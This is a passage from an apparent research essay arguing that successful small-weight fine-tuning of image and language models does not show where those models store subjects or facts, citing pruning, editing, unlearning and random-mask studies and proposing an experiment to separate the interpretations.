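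Chavhan and colleagues tested images that a model had memorized during fine-tuning, which is also how a new subject enters the weights. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ordinary photographs, 100 of which appeared 50 times each. They then generated many images from each caption, looked for near-identical groups, and found that the model had memorized eight of the 100. After they pruned the model, they found none with the same procedure. Eight images are a small sample. The test also used only captions, so the pruned model may still have kept the images, as the others did.

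In *ZipLoRA*, Shah, Ruiz and colleagues (2023) removed part of what a model had learned about an actual subject. They trained rank-64 LoRAs on SDXL, then set the smallest 90 per cent of entries by magnitude in each layer's weight update to zero. The sample pictures looked as good as before. They attribute this to the update's low rank, which makes much of its information redundant.

Shah and colleagues keep only the largest tenth of the update's entries in each layer, and the model can evidently still produce the subject without the rest. But the removed entries may make up little of the update. If the entries followed a bell curve, the largest tenth would account for about 44 per cent of the squared norm. The actual share is probably higher, because Shah and colleagues report that most entries are very close to zero. Their test keeps the same fraction of every layer, so it cannot show whether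 some layers matter more than others. Deleting the largest tenth and keeping the rest would test whether the subject depends on the largest entries.

A search for a taught subject would also need a different control. Textual Inversion can find an embedding for a dog that the model has never seen, so recovering the corgi after a removal would prove little by itself. Researchers can run the same search on the original model for comparison, which they can't do for memorized training images. They could restore one group of layers in a DreamBooth model to its original weights and count how many steps a search needs to recover the torn ear. If it needs as many steps as in the original model, the remaining fine-tuned weights probably hold little that helps draw this particular dog.

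## Why a small change that teaches a subject does not show where subjects are stored

An argument from personalization to storage usually has three steps:

1. Training only the weights in set S teaches the model a new subject.
2. Weights that are enough to teach a subject must hold it.
3. So the model stores subjects in S.

Experiments support step 1 for several choices of S. Step 2 is an assumption, and teaching more subjects through the same weights does not test it. Step 3 also goes further than the evidence, because it covers subjects the model learned in pretraining, such as the Eiffel Tower, while the evidence concerns dogs and toys that fine-tuning added.

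Step 2 is also ambiguous, because "hold" could describe S before training or after it. Weights can learn something new even if they did almost nothing beforehand. In *SaRA*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that picture quality barely changed in four versions of Stable Diffusion, even when they set the smallest 10 per cent of the weights to zero. They then adapted the models to new tasks by training only these smallest weights. In a separate test, they kept training a face model and followed the smallest 1 per cent of its weights. Only about one in a hundred of those was still below the original cut-off at the end, so which weights are idle seems to depend largely on when training stopped.

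### More than one set of weights is enough

If two sets of weights don't overlap and training either one is enough to teach a model the corgi, step 2 implies that the corgi is stored in both. That makes sense for two separately trained copies, because each copy stores the dog in the weights its trainer allowed to change. But both sets can't be the one place where the original model stores subjects. Token embeddings and the key and value matrices are two such sets, although training them doesn't produce equally good likenesses.

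Randomly chosen sets of weights make the problem worse, because nobody chose them for what they contain. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, trained randomly scattered weights in the query and value matrices of OPT, a family of language models. The scores below are averages over 11 language tasks for the 1.3-billion-weight model.

| What training changes | Share of the model's weights | Average score |
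|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 70.16 |
| LoRA | 0.12% | 70.81 |
| Random weights | 0.1% | 70.88 |
| Random weights | 0.01% | 70.34 |
| Random weights | 0.001% | 66.68 |

Two separately drawn masks, each selecting 0.1 per cent of the weights for training, would share less than one per cent of their selected weights, yet training with either should work about as well as full training. The tasks tested had only 1,000 training examples each, and most involve choosing between a few answers. With the full training data for one reading task, training 0.01 per cent of the weights gave a score of 74.5, compared with 81.2 for full training. Learning a dog's exact markings may require training more weights than learning to choose between a few answers.

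Randomly chosen weights can also learn specific facts. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (*LACUNA*, 2026) took profiles of 1,200 fictional people from an existing dataset, including email addresses, phone numbers and other details, and divided them into six groups. They assigned each group a random 5 per cent of the eligible weights, with no overlap between groups. They then continued the pretraining of two language models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, on ordinary text mixed with texts about these people. Each text about a person updated only the weights assigned to that person's group. Both models learned a useful number of the details, and the larger model learned more.

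The trained weights were hard to recognize afterwards. A classifier scored 0.485 at picking them out, compared with 0.438 for guessing. Training on ordinary text updated the whole model throughout, so other weights may have adapted to use the details. Even so, the trainer decided where the new information went, and choosing the location at random worked.

### A small change can draw on abilities in the frozen weights

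In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, in a Qwen2.5 language model with 8 billion weights. The model then answered 91 per cent of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Twenty-six bytes cannot hold arithmetic, the meaning of English sentences and a method for solving word problems, so nearly all of that must already have been in the frozen weights, and the 13 numbers made the model use it.

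The result depended on reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. When Morris and colleagues trained the model to imitate written solutions, it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to perform as well. Personalization is closer to imitation, because the loss compares the model's output with photographs that contain details new to the model. So learning a new corgi probably takes more than a few bytes, but the comparison with GSM8K still applies to fur, legs and the effects of light, which the model could already draw.

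Frozen weights can be useful even when they have learned nothing. In *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) left the weights of image classifiers at their random starting values and trained only the numbers in the normalization layers that scale and shift each feature. In a 110-layer network, these were 8,300 of 1.7 million parameters. Training them gave 69.5 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a test with ten kinds of picture, compared with 93.3 per cent for full training and 10 per cent for guessing. An 866-layer network reached 82 per cent. Between a quarter and a third of the scale factors ended up close to zero, which switched features off and accounted for part of the method's success.

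Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, left a network's weights at their random starting values. They gave each weight a score, adjusted the scores by gradient descent, and kept the 30 per cent of weights with the highest scores in each layer. In a Wide ResNet-50, this left 20.6 million weights, and the reduced network recognized 73.3 per cent of the pictures in ImageNet, a test with 1,000 categories. A fully trained ResNet-34, which has 21.8 million weights, had the same accuracy.

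The surviving weights kept the values they had before training, so everything the network learned was in the choice of which weights to keep. That choice could hold up to about 7.6 megabytes of information, since recording which 30 per cent of 69 million weights survive takes up to 0.88 bits per weight. The masks in Cones work the same way, except that they are applied to a network that can already generate images.

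These networks also show the limit of this objection. Whatever the classifiers learned had to be in the scale factors or the mask, because nothing else was trained. The frozen weights supplied features, but all the information about how to use them was in the small trained part.

### A change in one place can imitate a change in another

A new text feature can have the same effect on a layer as new weights. A change to one set of weights can also have the same effect as a change to another. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3, for a total factor of 6. Changing either the 2 to 3 or the 3 to 4.5 raises that factor to 9.

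In cross-attention, the value matrix $W_V$ comes first and an output matrix $W_O$ follows it. If the layer has a single attention head, meaning one set of attention proportions, any change $\Delta W_O$ to the output matrix has an exact counterpart in the value matrix:

$$(W_O + \Delta W_O)\,W_V = W_O\,(W_V + \Delta W_V), \qquad \Delta W_V = W_O^{-1}\,\Delta W_O\,W_V$$

This requires $W_O$ to have an inverse. The two models then produce identical pictures for every prompt, so nobody could tell from the pictures which matrix was trained. But restoring the original value matrix would remove the corgi from only one model. Stable Diffusion's layers have several heads with different attention proportions, so the counterpart is generally not exact there.

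Something similar happens when researchers change facts in language models. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts that a model called GPT-J knew, such as the country a city is in. They located each fact by causal tracing. This method adds noise to the name in the question until the model loses the answer, then puts back the original activations in a few neighbouring layers. With $p$ for the probability of the right answer, the tracing effect is

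$$\frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

They then used an editing method called ROME to make the model give a chosen false answer, editing one layer at a time. If facts are easiest to change where they are stored, edits should work best in layers with a large tracing effect. At layer 6, the usual choice, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8.

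ROME worked so well that there was little variation in success to explain. It succeeded on average 99 per cent of the time at layer 6 and above 96 per cent in every tested layer except the last. Hase and colleagues therefore tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the task was to make the model correctly answer the same noisy question that tracing uses.

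Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. Editing one layer can apparently override what several others contribute.

In a controlled test, *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) put information in a known place. It could identify that place accurately, but this did not predict where a later attempt to remove the information would work better. Because the place was known, the result cannot be explained by causal tracing failing to find where facts are stored. This suggests that a successful edit is also a poor guide to where information is stored.

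### Training uses whatever weights it may change

A small step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ on a set of weights S changes the loss by about

$$\Delta L \approx -\eta\,\lVert g_S \rVert^2$$

where $g_S$ is the gradient for those weights. Any set whose gradient is not zero can therefore lower the loss, at least at first. A random share $p$ of the weights has on average a share $p$ of the squared gradient, so training it at the usual rate makes slow progress, but a rate $1/p$ times higher makes up for that. The same proportion holds for an optimizer such as Adam.

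The best learning rates for Xu and Zhang's image classifiers closely followed this rule. On CIFAR-10, they were 0.00001 for full training, 0.001 for a random 1 per cent of the weights, 0.01 for 0.1 per cent and 0.1 for 0.01 per cent. Accuracy fell only from 98.5 to 97.8 per cent. Xu and Zhang note that earlier studies typically treated random masks as a weak baseline. Using the same learning rate for every set of weights can make random weights look much worse than they are.

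*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows how much the quality of an edit matters. Earlier researchers had looked for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads. They trained a simple classifier on each head's activations, picked the 16 heads that best distinguished true answers from false ones, and added a fixed vector to the output of each, which made the model more truthful. Wang and Veitch repeated this with 16 random selections of 16 heads. The edit worked far better on the chosen heads, which looked like good evidence that truthfulness was located there.

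But the fixed vectors came from the same activations used to choose the heads, so they may have suited those heads particularly well. Wang and Veitch replaced them with a rank-one LoRA that could act only through the selected heads, and trained it to favour true answers over false ones. The model did about as well with the 16 chosen heads as when they trained all heads, but it often did just as well with random heads.

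They then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them each matched full training on their own, and none of the five had stood out in the original search. The other 19 did less well, so heads are not all equivalent. The originally chosen heads also kept a slight advantage when the model had to rank fixed answers instead of writing its own. Truthfulness is also a general tendency that the model already had to some degree, whereas a corgi's torn ear is new information. The experiment still shows that a very small edit can work almost perfectly in a place with no special connection to the behaviour.

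Even the kind of layer that matters most in training may vary between networks. Cross-attention stood out in personalized image generators, but *Not All Layers Are Created Equal* cites research on language models in which LoRA gained most from the feed-forward layers and did not need to be applied to attention. Training can also make an earlier map of the network inaccurate. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) found that the components behind some attention-based skills in language models changed drastically as training updated the weights.

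### What a new subject's update must contain

The update still matters for a newly taught subject. The original model cannot draw the corgi with the torn ear, and the tuned model can, so whatever is specific to this dog must be in the update and, if training changed it, the new word's embedding.

This supports a weaker version of step 2, in which the weights that were enough to teach a new subject hold what is specific to it *afterwards*. The experiment by Boglioni and colleagues supports this version directly, because the researchers chose which weights would hold each person's details before training the model on them. When they gave a simple unlearning method the true locations, it erased the details well, and the erasure resisted later attempts to recover them. Leading unlearning methods without that information could stop the model from giving the answers, but they mostly changed the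 wrong weights, and the details could resurface.

A storage site in the sense used here can therefore exist, and removing it can work. But in this case the site was a set of randomly scattered weights, and a person's phone number was stored there because the program blocked changes to all the others. Likewise, a corgi taught by training only $W_K$ and $W_V$ is stored in those matrices because no other weights could change.

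The weaker version also does not cover training that may change every weight. A full DreamBooth update must contain the information specific to the dog, but some layers may hold most of it while others hold mainly information about the backgrounds of the photographs. Neither the size of each layer's change nor a separate run that trains one layer alone shows which layers in the full update hold the information about the dog.

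### When one place beats random places

A defender of storage claims can point out that some sets of trainable weights work better than others of the same size. If training the key and value weights consistently works better than training the same number of randomly chosen weights, something about the key and value weights must explain the difference.

Frankle and colleagues ran this kind of control. They trained two random weights per feature instead of the scale and shift. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 17 to 21 percentage points. Matching the two normalization parameters took between 8 and 16 random weights per feature.

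The normalization parameters had a large and consistent advantage, but they held no prior knowledge of pictures, because the whole network was random. They did better because each one controls an entire feature, while an ordinary weight changes only a small part of one. Key and value matrices may have a similar advantage, because all the text passes through them and a small change there can affect every later layer.

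Some recent comparisons in language models also favour chosen places. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) trained LoRAs in 12 of a model's 36 layers. Layers chosen with a short calibration test gave 25.0 per cent lower perplexity (lower is better) than random layers, or about 12.3 against 16.4, calculated from the reported gap of 4.10. Training all 36 layers did far better, with a perplexity of 5.75. The first 12 and last 12 layers also beat the random ones, although nobody had selected them for what they contained. Every run used the same hyperparameters, which Xu and Zhang's results suggest can put some sets at a disadvantage.

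*Where to Adapt Matters* (2026) found that choosing layers by similarity, rather than at random, helped less on the task being taught than on other questions. A Llama model with about a billion weights scored 52.2 per cent on mathematics after training in layers chosen by similarity, and 51.4 per cent after training in the same number of random layers. On common-sense questions outside the training, the scores were 31.8 and 27.1 per cent. The choice of layers mainly protected what the model could already do. Zarei and colleagues found something similar when they taught PixArt-α a new subject through only some of its blocks.

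*Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (2024) traces a generated picture to the training images behind it by making the model unlearn the picture. This worked better when training changed only the attention weights than when it changed all the weights, and it again worked best when training changed only the key and value weights of cross-attention. However, each restriction also reduced the number of weights trained, so some of the improvement may come from that reduction. Training a random set of weights as large as the key and value set would show how much.

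Comparing changes to different parts of a model under an equal budget gives evidence about those parts. But one part may do better because it controls other layers, is easier to train, or can be changed with less risk of damage. Showing that it stores subjects also requires removing something from it.

### An experiment that would separate the readings

The experiment could start with 10 ordinary subjects, such as dogs and mugs, and 10 unusual ones, such as abstract sculptures. The frozen weights should help more with the ordinary subjects. If training a small set of weights works equally well for both kinds, it becomes less plausible that those weights only combine existing abilities. The experiment would hold out some photographs of each subject for scoring likeness, so that copying the training photographs does not raise the score.

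Several base models are necessary because findings about one may not hold for another. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) reports that causal tracing located knowledge mainly in the first layer of the text encoder in early versions of Stable Diffusion, but could not find a similar location in SDXL or DeepFloyd, another image generator. Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, PixArt-α and FLUX would be a reasonable selection because they differ in how the text prompt influences the image.

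For each subject, researchers would train the candidate set of weights and at least a dozen random sets of the same size. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) also matches parameter counts when it compares chosen and random components in language models. Some random sets should consist of scattered weights and others of whole matrices, since the form of a set can matter as much as its location. Every set needs its own search for the best learning rate and number of steps.

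The next part would train all the weights on each subject and then restore one set S to its original values. Let $A$ be the likeness to the held-out photographs, $\theta_0$ the original weights, $\Delta W$ the full update and $\Delta W_S$ the part of it in S. The share of the new likeness that disappears is

$$R(S) = \frac{A(\theta_0 + \Delta W) - A(\theta_0 + \Delta W - \Delta W_S)}{A(\theta_0 + \Delta W) - A(\theta_0)}$$

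Suppose the original model scores 0.35 on DINO when asked for a dog, the tuned model scores 0.67, and restoring S lowers this to 0.45. Then $R(S) = 0.22/0.32$, or about 69 per cent. Researchers should compare this with the result for random sets whose updates are as large as $\Delta W_S$, because undoing a larger change is likely to do more damage wherever it is in the model. They would also restore everything except S, to see whether the model can still draw the subject with the update to S alone.

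A low score after restoring S might mean only that the usual prompt no longer works. The researchers would therefore also search for new inputs that still work, as in the tests on memorized images, and run the same search on the original model as a control.

The last part concerns subjects the model knew from pretraining. The researchers would fine-tune only S to make the model forget the Eiffel Tower, do the same with random sets, and then search for inputs that make the model draw it again. They would also check that the model can still draw other towers.

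Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, looked for the neurons behind individual facts in LLaMA3-8b, a language model, using several wordings of each question. For 77 per cent of the facts, the neurons depended strongly on the wording under all three search methods. Erasing the neurons for one wording rarely affected the model's answers to the other wordings. Erasing the neurons for all wordings removed the facts more effectively but roughly doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text.

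The possible readings predict different results:

| Reading | Teaching through S alone | Restoring S after full training | Forgetting a known subject through S |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model stores subjects in S | Probably better than random sets | Removes the likeness, even after a search | Selective, and hard to reverse |
| S is a convenient way in | Better than random sets | Little worse than restoring random sets | Prompts fail, but a search recovers the subject |
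| Most sets will do | About as good as random sets | Loss depends mainly on the size of the change | Similar for S and random sets |

The model might store subjects learned in fine-tuning in different places from those learned in pretraining. For example, fine-tuning could store a new dog mostly in cross-attention even if pretraining had spread the Eiffel Tower across the whole network.

Researchers have already run parts of this experiment. Liao and colleagues compared selected with random key and value weights in Stable Diffusion at an equal budget, and the two came out close on likeness. In *Diffu-LoRA*, a learned allocation of ranks followed prompts better than a uniform LoRA on all six subjects in a detailed comparison, but neither allocation was random. Boglioni and colleagues combined teaching in known places with removal, but they did so in language models, not diffusion models.

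For subjects known from pretraining, Zarei and colleagues come closest to testing where a subject is stored. For each artist, they used their method for locating blocks to choose five of PixArt-α's 28, then fine-tuned only those five to make the model forget the artist's style. Across 30 artists, this removed the styles about as well as fine-tuning every block and did less damage to related styles. They measured forgetting with prompts. The experiment would test storage if it also fine-tuned five random blocks for comparison and searched for inputs that restore the style.
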